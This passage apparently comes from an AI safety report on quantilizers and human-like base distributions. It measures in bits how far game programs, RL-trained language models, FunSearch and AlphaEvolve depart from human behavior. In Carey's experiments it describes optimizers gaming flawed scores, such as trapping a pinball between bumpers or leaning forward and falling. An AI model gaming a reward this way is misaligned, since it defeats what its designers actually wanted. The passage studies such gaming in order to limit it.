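Finding a good way to divide a job could be expensive, because the faults in a division may not appear until the pieces are put together. Trying 1,000 ways to divide a job the size of the Bun port would cost $165 million if each were carried out in full. Small trials like Sumner's, which covered three files, are much cheaper but can miss problems. He discovered only after the full translation that many parts of the new code depended on each other in circles, and he had to run two more rounds of work to sort them out.

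Whoever divides the task into steps also sees the whole plan. If a model does this, and developers select among its proposals by how well the finished plans score, they are selecting combinations of steps, and counting the selection applied to each step no longer covers the risk. The researchers chose the steps themselves for the Hanoi puzzle, and Sumner directed the process for Bun. Designers who give this job to a model would also need to count the selection they apply to its plans.

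## What staying close to human play costs in games

Games let researchers measure how much a system gives up by behaving like a person. Players have ratings, and websites store millions of human games, so they can train one program to imitate people and another to win, then compare the two.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. One of its neural networks was trained on human games to predict which move a strong player would choose. AlphaGo used these predictions to select moves to examine, then searched through the positions that could follow.

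Imitation without search is much weaker. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Go programs that only imitated people had not passed the middle of the expert range on online servers, even when they were trained on masters' games.

AlphaGo's most famous move was its 37th in the second game. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000, or 13 bits, but played it because its search favored it. A program could not have played it if it were limited to moves that at least one in 1,000 strong players would choose.

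The example shows that a strong search will sometimes pick a move that people almost never play, but not how much AlphaGo would have lost by playing a more ordinary one. The best common move may have been nearly as good. The 13-bit figure is also too high if other moves were equally strong, because finding any one of them would have taken less selection.

A single move is also not enough to estimate how far a whole game departs from human play. A player makes roughly 100 moves in a long game of Go. If AlphaGo had been just twice as likely as a human expert to choose each of its moves, the difference would total about 100 bits, and move 37 would account for little of it.

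DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used no human games. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human. Jacob and colleagues note that people find such programs' moves hard to understand, even when they can query the program about a position.

So programs don't need human examples in games between two opponents, and the best ones often play differently from people. But unusual moves aren't always a sign of strength, because even an amateur-level program can play unlike people if it never learned from them. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, a Go program that also learned by playing itself, ranging from upper-amateur to superhuman level. The three versions matched human professionals' moves about 35%, 43% and 43% of the time, compared with 58% for a program trained to imitate professionals.

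### Searching with a penalty for unusual moves

Between imitation and free search, a designer can let a program search but penalize it for departing from human play. Jacob and colleagues use the formula

U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where π is the program's strategy, τ is a model of human play, u is the expected reward and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two strategies. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 0 the program ignores the penalty, and as λ grows it becomes an imitator.

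For a single decision with known rewards, the best strategy multiplies the human probability of each action by exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's expected reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose people choose two actions equally often, and one is worth 0.01 more on a scale from 0 to 1. The program chooses the better action about 1.1 times as often as the other at λ = 0.1, 2.7 times as often at λ = 0.01, and about 22,000 times as often at λ = 0.001. The penalty applies only to the average departure from human play, so it doesn't provide a quantilizer's guarantee.

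In chess and Go, the standard search method already contains a similar penalty, and a setting called c_puct controls its strength. Higher values keep the program closer to its model of human play. For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Maia, a set of programs that imitate players at particular ratings. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. They added a small search of 50 simulated lines per move to each network, then measured how often the program predicted the human move and how often it beat the same network without search. The chess figures are for the Maia model of players rated 1900 to 1999.

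| c_puct | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: score against imitator | Go: human moves predicted | Go: score against imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Up to a point, search made the programs both stronger and more humanlike. This makes sense because people plan ahead too, and a network that only imitates their moves misses some of that planning. In chess, search improved predictions of human moves by 0.8 percentage points for games with three minutes per player, and by 2.2 points for games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, where people have more time to think.

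Only the last step, to a c_puct of 0.5, made the programs worse than the imitators at predicting human moves. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of ten to one, the most human-like setting gained about 350 points over imitation in chess and 340 in Go. Relaxing the penalty to 0.5 added roughly another 145 points in chess and 230 in Go. The penalty therefore reduced strength, but the programs got more than half of the measured gain while predicting human moves better than the imitators did.

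The Go imitator still won 3.6% of its games against the strongest version, so picking out whole games that it won would take only about 4.8 bits of selection. Some of these wins probably depended on the opponent's mistakes, so no choice of moves could guarantee them. Even so, a win can be far more common in human-like play than any particular sequence of winning moves.

These tests can't show how close a human-like program could come to AlphaZero. Every version used a small search and judged positions with a network trained on human games. None played against people, and the Maia model without search was hundreds of rating points weaker than the players it imitated, so much of the improvement may have been catching up with those players.

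### Diplomacy, where the other players matter

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They give orders at the same time, and a player rarely wins without help from others. Researchers often use a version in which players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves. Under the scoring system in these experiments, seven equally skilled players average 14.3% each.

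Jacob and colleagues first tested one program with search against six copies of the imitator. They then tested it in a mixed pool of eight programs, including one that searched without a penalty.

| Penalty (λ) | Score against six imitators | Score in mixed pool | Unpenalized rival in same pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
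| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| 0 | 46.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

With a strong penalty (λ = 0.1), the program predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and played better than it, but scored less than half as much as the unpenalized rival in the mixed pool. A weak penalty (λ = 0.001) did not hurt the program's play and may have improved it. The program scored about six points more against the imitators than it did with no penalty, and it predicted human moves more accurately. Its lead over the rival in the mixed pool was small enough to be due to chance.

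Even the unpenalized programs stayed fairly close to human play. A player with four units has around 450,000 possible combinations of orders, and each program considered at most 30 to which the imitator gave a high probability. The comparison therefore measures how an extra penalty affects performance when human examples have already narrowed the search.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues tested two versions of a program called Diplodocus against people. They trained both versions through self-play, with a penalty for departing from how humans play. The test covered 200 games and 62 people of varied skill. Each game had six people and one program, and the people did not know which player was the program.

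The two Diplodocus versions averaged 27% and 26%, higher than any other participant who played more than two games. DORA, which was trained without human games, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA had been superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so its weakness came from the larger game, where it had to work with people whose habits it had never learned.

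Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error, about four points for each Diplodocus version, are too wide to establish that either version beats the best humans. They are also too wide to separate either version clearly from BRBot, which averaged 23%. BRBot was trained to score as high as it could against imitators of people, with no penalty for departing from human play itself. In a larger test against other programs, the Diplodocus versions clearly outscored BRBot, with 28% and 29% to its 18%.

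Starting from human play wasn't enough. Another program, DNVI, began by imitating people and then trained without a penalty for departing from human play. It drifted away from that play and scored only 15% in the test against other programs.

However, Diplodocus hardly restricted its own moves. When planning a turn, it assumed each player's λ could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, but from the second turn on it chose its own move with λ = 0.0001. The tournament is therefore good evidence that a program benefits from expecting people to play as humans usually do, but much weaker evidence that it benefits from playing that way itself.

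The benefit also depends on the task. A plan that needs other people's cooperation resembles Diplomacy, because an unfamiliar move may confuse the people it relies on. The search for a new catalyst is more like Go in that respect, because a chemical reaction doesn't depend on what chemists expect.

### Beating the players in the training data

A program can also become stronger than the people it imitates without searching for wins. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% divide evenly among six mistakes. A faithful imitator plays the best move 40% of the time. A program that always chooses the most common move plays the best one every time, which takes only 1.3 bits of selection. It has no score to exploit, because it selects moves by how common they are.

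*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in chess. The researchers trained models to predict the text of games from the website Lichess, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw the moves and results but not the ratings or the rules. The researchers then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most likely outputs. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move with the probability it predicted, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely one.

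At a temperature near zero, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced the chance of winning. The lower temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

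The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one who makes extra random mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, the higher-rated group's moves were less varied. Averaging can't correct a mistake that most players share, and MAKER's voting has the same limit.

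Jacob and colleagues report that the weakest Maia programs appear to beat the players they imitate, while the strongest plays worse than the players it imitates in all but the fastest games, where people have little time to plan. Averaging many players' moves can remove careless errors, but it doesn't supply the planning that stronger players do. Zhang and colleagues likewise say their results are not evidence that a model can find new solutions beyond those of a human expert.

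In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues studied the question outside games. They generated a large set of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. When each expert got only 20% of the facts right but their errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

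Real experts often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also tested experts with different specialties. A model could still outperform every individual if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. It could then learn law from lawyers and medicine from doctors, even if most people were wrong about both.

They describe a third possibility that matters more for discovery. If one expert knows who founded a town and another knows where that person was born, a model might combine the two facts to work out where the town's founder was born, which neither expert could do alone. This would extend a base distribution beyond what any one person knows without selecting for a high score. But a new scientific theory may take much more than joining two known facts.

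### Carey's experiments with quantilizers

Unlike these systems, the ones Carey trained were approximate quantilizers. He used three simulated environments, each with a stated score that differed from what he wanted. For each environment, he collected human demonstrations, kept the fraction q that ranked highest by the stated score, and trained a network to imitate them. He compared these networks with ones that imitated all the demonstrations and with systems trained to maximize the stated score.

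| Environment | Stated score | What Carey wanted | What the maximizer did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points without a bumper trick | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

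The quantilizers beat the maximizer by Carey's true measure in all three environments, but they did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the maximizer is the only baseline for which this is true in all three environments.

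Video Pinball should have been the best case, because it was the only environment that met the requirement of Taylor's guarantee that hidden effects could not be good. But the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and Carey's networks only approximated one from a limited set of examples.

A shortage of data may explain some of the results. At q = 0.01, about 38 demonstrations remain in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A network trained on four games could easily play worse than one trained on 380, even if the four were the best. Hopper's demonstrations were also favorable, because people who leaned further forward tended to do better by the true measure too.

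The experiments therefore support limited selection over maximizing a flawed score, but give little evidence that limited selection improves on imitation. They were also small, with five training runs for each setting. Carey gives 0.125 as the lowest q in his methods, but his results include 0.1 and 0.01, so it is not entirely clear how he chose the setting that did best.

### What games leave out

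Chess and Go have exact scores, so a program that searches harder for wins does win more games, and any restriction on its search is likely to make it win fewer. When a score is flawed, some of the maximizer's apparent advantage is false, as it was when Carey's system trapped the pinball. Comparing an imitator with AlphaZero may therefore overstate how much worse a limited optimizer would do on a task that nobody can score exactly.

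Systems can also practice easily in games. AlphaZero could lose millions of times while it learned, but a company can't run millions of failed drug trials. If a system can't get that much practice, or a good enough simulation to practice in, human examples are harder to replace. Unrestricted optimization then works less well, so staying close to human behavior sacrifices less performance.

Finally, a move in an ordinary game can't do hidden harm. The worst that move 37 could have done was lose a game of Go, while an operator at a chemical plant who takes an action that her colleagues would take one time in 10,000 may be risking far more. Ratings can therefore measure how much strength a program loses by staying close to human play, but not how much harm this would prevent elsewhere.

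## Do language models already contain the answers that training brings out?

The programs in those games started from records of human moves. For most other tasks, the nearest thing to a human-like base distribution is a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers usually then train it with reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

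Training raises language models' scores a lot, and there are two possible explanations. The base model may already give the right answers occasionally, so that training only makes them more common. A designer could then measure how much selection the training applied, and could get the same answers by sampling the base model and checking the results. Or training may lead to answers that the base model almost never gives, in which case a system kept close to the base model would almost never give them either.

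A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so whether it already contains an answer is a matter of degree. Even a program that picked word fragments at random would eventually write a correct proof. But picking 100 particular fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 1,660 bits of selection, which is more than any plausible safety margin would allow. A designer needs to know whether getting the right answers from a model takes a few bits of selection or a few hundred.

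### Counting selection by repeated sampling

Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 samples, a quantilizer needs 8 bits of selection to make success nearly certain. Drawing 256 answers and checking them all also counts as 8 bits, because both methods can make any given answer at most 256 times as likely.

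Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with trained versions of the same models on several sets of mathematics problems. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, with up to 32 billion parameters. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on questions about images, starting from models that already had some further training. The trained models did better on a single try, but the starting models caught up and often went ahead when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 tries at each problem.

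The table shows one model, Qwen2.5-7B, at successive points in its training. Omni-MATH and MATH500 are sets of competition problems, and the model trained on Omni-MATH problems other than the ones used to test it.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
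| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Longer training kept improving the model's success rate on the first try, but from step 150 on it reduced the number of problems the model could solve within 256 tries. The early results are closer to a tie than a win for the base model. When Yue and colleagues tested six training algorithms, all six stayed slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at 256 tries, and three did on Omni-MATH.

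The first row is encouraging for a designer with a reliable checker. With 8 bits of selection, the untrained model solved 69% of the Omni-MATH problems, far more than any trained version solved on one try. Sampling takes up to 256 times as much computing per problem, but it makes no answer more than 256 times as likely as it was on a single try, a limit that training doesn't guarantee.

The base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) confirms the general pattern for two smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

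Some of these successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Among school-level word problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 of 25 had at least one properly reasoned solution. On the AIME, five out of six did, leaving aside one ambiguous case. Guessing is less of a concern in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

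Keeping a model close to its starting point during training did not preserve its rarer solutions. When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty for departing from the starting model, accuracy on one try hardly changed, but the share of problems solved at least once in 128 tries (pass@128) was much lower than without the penalty. Uncommon answers can apparently still disappear when training penalizes only the average departure.

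Training on another model's work had the opposite effect. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a Qwen model on solutions written by its stronger R1 model, and the trained model beat the original at every number of samples tested. This kind of training changes the base distribution itself, so a designer would have to check its safety again.

### Better answers without training

If a base model already contains the right answers, a different way of sampling might bring them out. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method needs no checker, because it selects answers only by their probability under the base model.

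Lowering the temperature, the common method, sharpens the choice of each word fragment rather than the choice of complete answer, and the results can differ. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 40%, and another leads to three different answers with probability 20% each. Sharpening each fragment favors the second opening, because its answers total 60%, and produces the most likely answer only 16% of the time. Sharpening complete answers by the same power produces it 84% of the time.

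Nobody can list every possible answer to a long problem, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point and rewrites from there. It then keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favors more likely text. In their main test, this method generated about nine times as much text as ordinary sampling.

Sharpened sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. But lowering the temperature alone raised it to 69.0%, so most of the gain came from that simpler method. On a set of programming problems, sharpened sampling scored 57.3% and the trained model 53.7%, though that model had trained only on mathematics. Later methods are faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports cutting delay tenfold with similar results. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo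 and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8% on MATH500 and speeds of up to 12.6 times the original across its tests.

This kind of sampling makes the less likely answers even rarer, so a particular harmful answer becomes more common only if it was already among the likelier ones. That should suit a cautious designer, but the sampling also suppresses brilliant answers that hardly anyone would give. Like MAKER's voting, it doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

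Karan and Du's sampling method has limits on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. It raised accuracy on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. It gave no consistent gain on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The sampler itself may be partly responsible, because the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more responses got stuck repeating themselves.

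### Answers that training seems to add

Standard reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a model anything it never does. The usual algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem and favors the better ones, so it has nothing to favor when every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem one time in 1,000, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. This is a reason to expect ordinary training to make a model more reliable at what it already sometimes does. Experiments that aim to teach it something new have to change the procedure.

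One change is to train for much longer, as *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) did. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as the main evidence that training can extend what a model can do. It singles out the gains on puzzles made from grids of letters, which the base model did poorly. A model has more room to improve at a task it has rarely practiced than at school mathematics, which it has already read a great deal of.

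Sun and colleagues tried to settle the question with a task no model could have seen. They took an old computer game about sorting robots by the colored patterns on their tapes, invented a programming language for it, and generated new puzzles. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 samples per puzzle. Training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress.

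They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which improved the partial scores but left complete solutions below one in 10,000. After that, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the finished model solved the whole family of puzzles.

Partial credit showed which failed attempts were closer to a solution. Each training step used 768 attempts, so even at a success rate of one in 10,000, the model would have produced a complete solution only about once every 13 steps. That was apparently enough for training to build on.

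The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model a long way from where it started, but it doesn't show how far. The starting model failed 128 times on each of 100 test puzzles, or 12,800 times in total. If the attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that its average success rate was below about one in 4,300, which means at least 12 bits of selection. The true figure could be 13 bits or 1,000. The starting model had also already been trained to follow instructions, so it wasn't a pure imitator of human text.

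Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher model instead of partial credit. They sampled each model 256 times per problem to find the problems it could barely solve or couldn't solve. The teacher wrote worked solutions to a few of these, and they trained the model on the solutions before applying reinforcement learning to a suitable range of problems. They repeated this for three rounds, adding 20 to 43 worked solutions each time.

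The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five starting models and three sets of mathematics problems, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the curriculum raised pass@256 from 40.0% to 52.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 26.7% to 45.6% on the 2025 AIME.

The experiment doesn't establish that reinforcement learning can invent new solutions, because a teacher supplied some of them. At least three of the five models had received further training before it began. The figures are also inconsistent. For one model, the percentages imply that 53 problems were unsolved at the start, while a separate count gives 86.

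The test setup may also explain part of the gain. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 or 2025 AIME problems on its first try, while Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base solved about 20%. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but such a large gap suggests that the prompt or the limit on answer length also mattered. A model with an artificially low starting score can improve just by recovering abilities it already had.

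### What changes inside an answer

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked patterns of activity inside a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as it trained. Training mostly strengthened patterns related to layout, such as step breaks and the markers around a final answer. When they artificially strengthened these patterns in the untrained model, its score under strict formatting rules rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Its accuracy changed much less when they ignored formatting in scoring the answers.

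Part of the early improvement on mathematics tests comes from putting the answer where the checking program looks for it. Training for another 2,000 steps also improved the mathematics itself, raising the score with formatting ignored from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Du and colleagues then took a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and collected 29 school-level word problems that it got right only after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29. A modest amount of selection, about 2 bits, explains this result, because the base model got these problems right on 23.5% of single samples. They had counted as unsolved because the base model failed on them when it always took its most likely next word. Problems that are really beyond a model's ability would be a harder test.

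Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They let the base model write the answer except where the two models' most likely next word fragments differed. At those places, about 4% of the text, they used the trained model's choice. This recovered 90.5% of training's improvement in first-try accuracy. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, made the results worse.

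| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | 1 try | 4 tries | 16 tries | 64 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed choices | 19.0% | 29.7% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base model solved slightly more problems in four tries than the trained model did in one, so training helped about as much as picking from four tries with a perfect checker, which is 2 bits of selection. At 256 tries, training gave no benefit. But the mixture solved more problems than the trained model, so the trained model's choices could be more useful than its own results suggest. The mixture's lead over the base model could be due to chance.

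Zhang and colleagues caution that a limited number of samples can't reveal everything a model can write, and that their results don't establish that training creates new lines of reasoning. The 2-bit figure also measures only how rare correct answers were, which is little evidence of how far training moved the model overall. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model only 3.2. That change is harmless in a mathematics answer, but because of it a designer can't assume that Taylor's bound for 2 bits covers the trained model. To get that bound, she would have to sample the base model four times instead.

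### From contest problems to important tasks

All these counts assume that someone can recognize a correct answer. Without a checker, a correct solution that appears once in 256 samples is hidden among 255 wrong ones. The problem exists even at 16 samples. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the base model produced at least one correct answer in 16 samples for 30% of the AIME problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 17%. The trained model's figures were 40% and 26%. Reinforcement learning is therefore more useful where nobody can check answers as the model produces them, because it has already used a checker during training.

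When a base model never solves a problem, pass@k gives only a lower limit on the selection required, just as a record of human failures does. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures put the chance of success below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. A chance that low means that at least 6.4 bits of selection are required. None of these experiments recorded close to the three million failures needed to show that a task is outside a 20-bit margin.

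The problems are mostly school mathematics, contest problems and short programs, and most of the models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Many people have solved similar problems and written up their solutions, so it's not surprising that a model trained on human text can solve them occasionally. An open research problem may have no such examples. We also can't tell from these tests whether larger base models would produce a wider range of good answers or gain more from further training.

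It is also unclear whether the base models learned only from human writing. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work that traces the "Alright" opening to Qwen3's training data. If that data included reasoning written by other AI systems, Qwen3-4B-Base may have picked up habits that those systems learned through reinforcement learning. A count of selection that starts from such a model would leave out the selection that happened before the model was trained. This can't explain all the evidence, since Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1, which Meta released before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1.

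For checkable problems of this kind, the evidence favors the view that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes answers the model could already give more common. Byrnes's rough estimate of 10 bits fits most of this evidence. The clearest exception is Sun and colleagues' puzzles, where partial credit guided the training. Many engineering tasks also offer partial credit, so developers could use the same method to move a system much further from human behavior.

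### How far the strongest systems have moved

The strongest AI systems are not base models. *Scalable Power Sampling* describes the frontier of language-model reasoning as largely defined by reinforcement learning, and developers also train new models on the outputs of older ones. When such a system solves a hard problem, that doesn't directly show that a system restricted to near-human behavior could have solved it. The base model might have found the same solution in 1,000 tries, which would take about 10 bits of optimization, or it might have needed more tries than anyone could run. Treating the trained system as the new base distribution wouldn't solve this problem, because its developer could no longer rely on the safety of ordinary human behavior.

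A more direct test would be to give the same problem to the version of the model from before reinforcement learning and count how many attempts it needs to solve it. If each attempt cost $10, testing for 10 bits (about 1,000 attempts) would cost about $10,000, and testing for 20 bits (about a million attempts) would cost about $10 million. Failure would still leave open how rare the solution was, but a single success would show that a model trained only to predict text could find the answer, provided the developer had made sure that no solution was in the training data.

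## How much selection recent scientific and engineering results used

If researchers report how many candidates they tried for each one that worked, the amount of selection behind their discovery can be calculated in bits. For most recent results, the count covers only part of the optimization, because the candidates came from a model whose developers had already shifted its output away from human text by an unknown amount.

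### Breeding programs with FunSearch

In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which combines a language model with a program that scores the model's suggestions. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch's results as the first discoveries made on established open problems with a language model.

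The user writes the scoring program and a skeleton that leaves one crucial function open. FunSearch takes two earlier versions of that function from its database, favoring short ones with high scores, and prompts the language model, which doesn't change during the search, to write the next version. It runs the new version, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score. The database is divided into separate populations called islands. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island.

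FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets*, which are sets of points on a grid with no three in a line. The grid has three positions in each dimension, and lines can wrap around its edges. In eight dimensions, the largest previously known cap set contained 496 of the 6,561 points. FunSearch found one with 512, but only in four of 140 runs.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say they used about a million samples to get their results. If each of the 140 runs used that many, they sampled 35 million programs per success, which is 25 bits of selection. If the million covers all the runs, it is 18 bits. The first reading is more likely, because a related result alone took about two million programs.

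That result was a full-size *admissible set*, a collection of 3,003 vectors that describes how to combine small cap sets into large ones. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports how changing one part of FunSearch at a time affected the search for this set.

| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Full method | 2 of 5 |
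| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| No breeding (always the original prompt) | 0 of 5 |
| A different language model, StarCoder | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes to the code, no language model | 0 of 5 |

The version without breeding is the closest to a quantilizer, since it draws every program from the same distribution and keeps the best. If its five runs drew two million programs each, their failure puts the chance of success from the original prompt below about one in three million, so success would take more than 21 bits of selection. The full method did better because each prompt included recent high-scoring programs, which kept changing the distribution it sampled from. The number of programs measures how much work FunSearch did, but not how unusual its final program was under the original prompt, so Taylor's bound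 for the best of two million draws doesn't apply.

Random changes did far worse than a language model trained on human code, which made useful suggestions much more often. After more than 50 million programs, the random search was still at least 240 vectors short, even though the researchers had tuned the changes to try to make some of FunSearch's best programs reachable.

The model's tendency to produce symmetric sets also helped, although the score did not reward symmetry. In a smaller version of the problem, fewer than 1% of full-size sets have a certain symmetry, yet all three runs that found a full-size set found a symmetric one. If the runs had picked among full-size sets at random, the chance of this would have been less than one in a million. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think FunSearch tends to find symmetric sets because shorter programs can describe them, and because models trained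 on human code write code like a person's. They noticed the symmetry by reading one of the programs, and found the set of 3,003 by restricting the search to symmetric sets.

FunSearch was more reliable on online bin packing, a practical problem in which a program has to put items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, placing each one as it arrives. All ten runs beat the two standard methods. On one test with 10,000 items, the programs used on average 0.44% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.9% for the better standard method. Each run may still have selected from a very large number of programs.

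### AlphaEvolve and the selection people do

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, uses the same cycle of writing, scoring and breeding. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Tao, Gómez-Serrano and Wagner used it on problems from several areas of mathematics. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), they tried 67 problems, matched the best-known construction on most and improved on it for several.

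If "several" means between four and eight, AlphaEvolve set a record on one problem in every 8 to 17, which corresponds to three to four bits of selection. This figure excludes all the programs it tried on each problem, so it can't be compared with FunSearch's 25 bits. It also counts every matched record as a failure, although some of those records may be impossible to beat.

Neither kind of count includes the selection that people do. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that best guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Each time an expert rejected a result and rewrote the rules, she was also selecting. This selection also matters for safety, because the experts were discovering what their own scores had left out. They could take months because an invalid construction does no damage.

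Engineers use AlphaEvolve in much the same way. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using it to speed up a method for computing on encrypted data that runs on Google's AI chips. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator, and only correct, high-scoring programs go back into the database. To convert any speed gain into bits, we would need to know how many programs AlphaEvolve discarded.

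### Open problems with a proof checker

FunSearch works best when a score rises gradually as candidates improve. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving because they saw no clear way to give a proof such a score. More recent systems write whole proofs, and a checker only accepts or rejects them.

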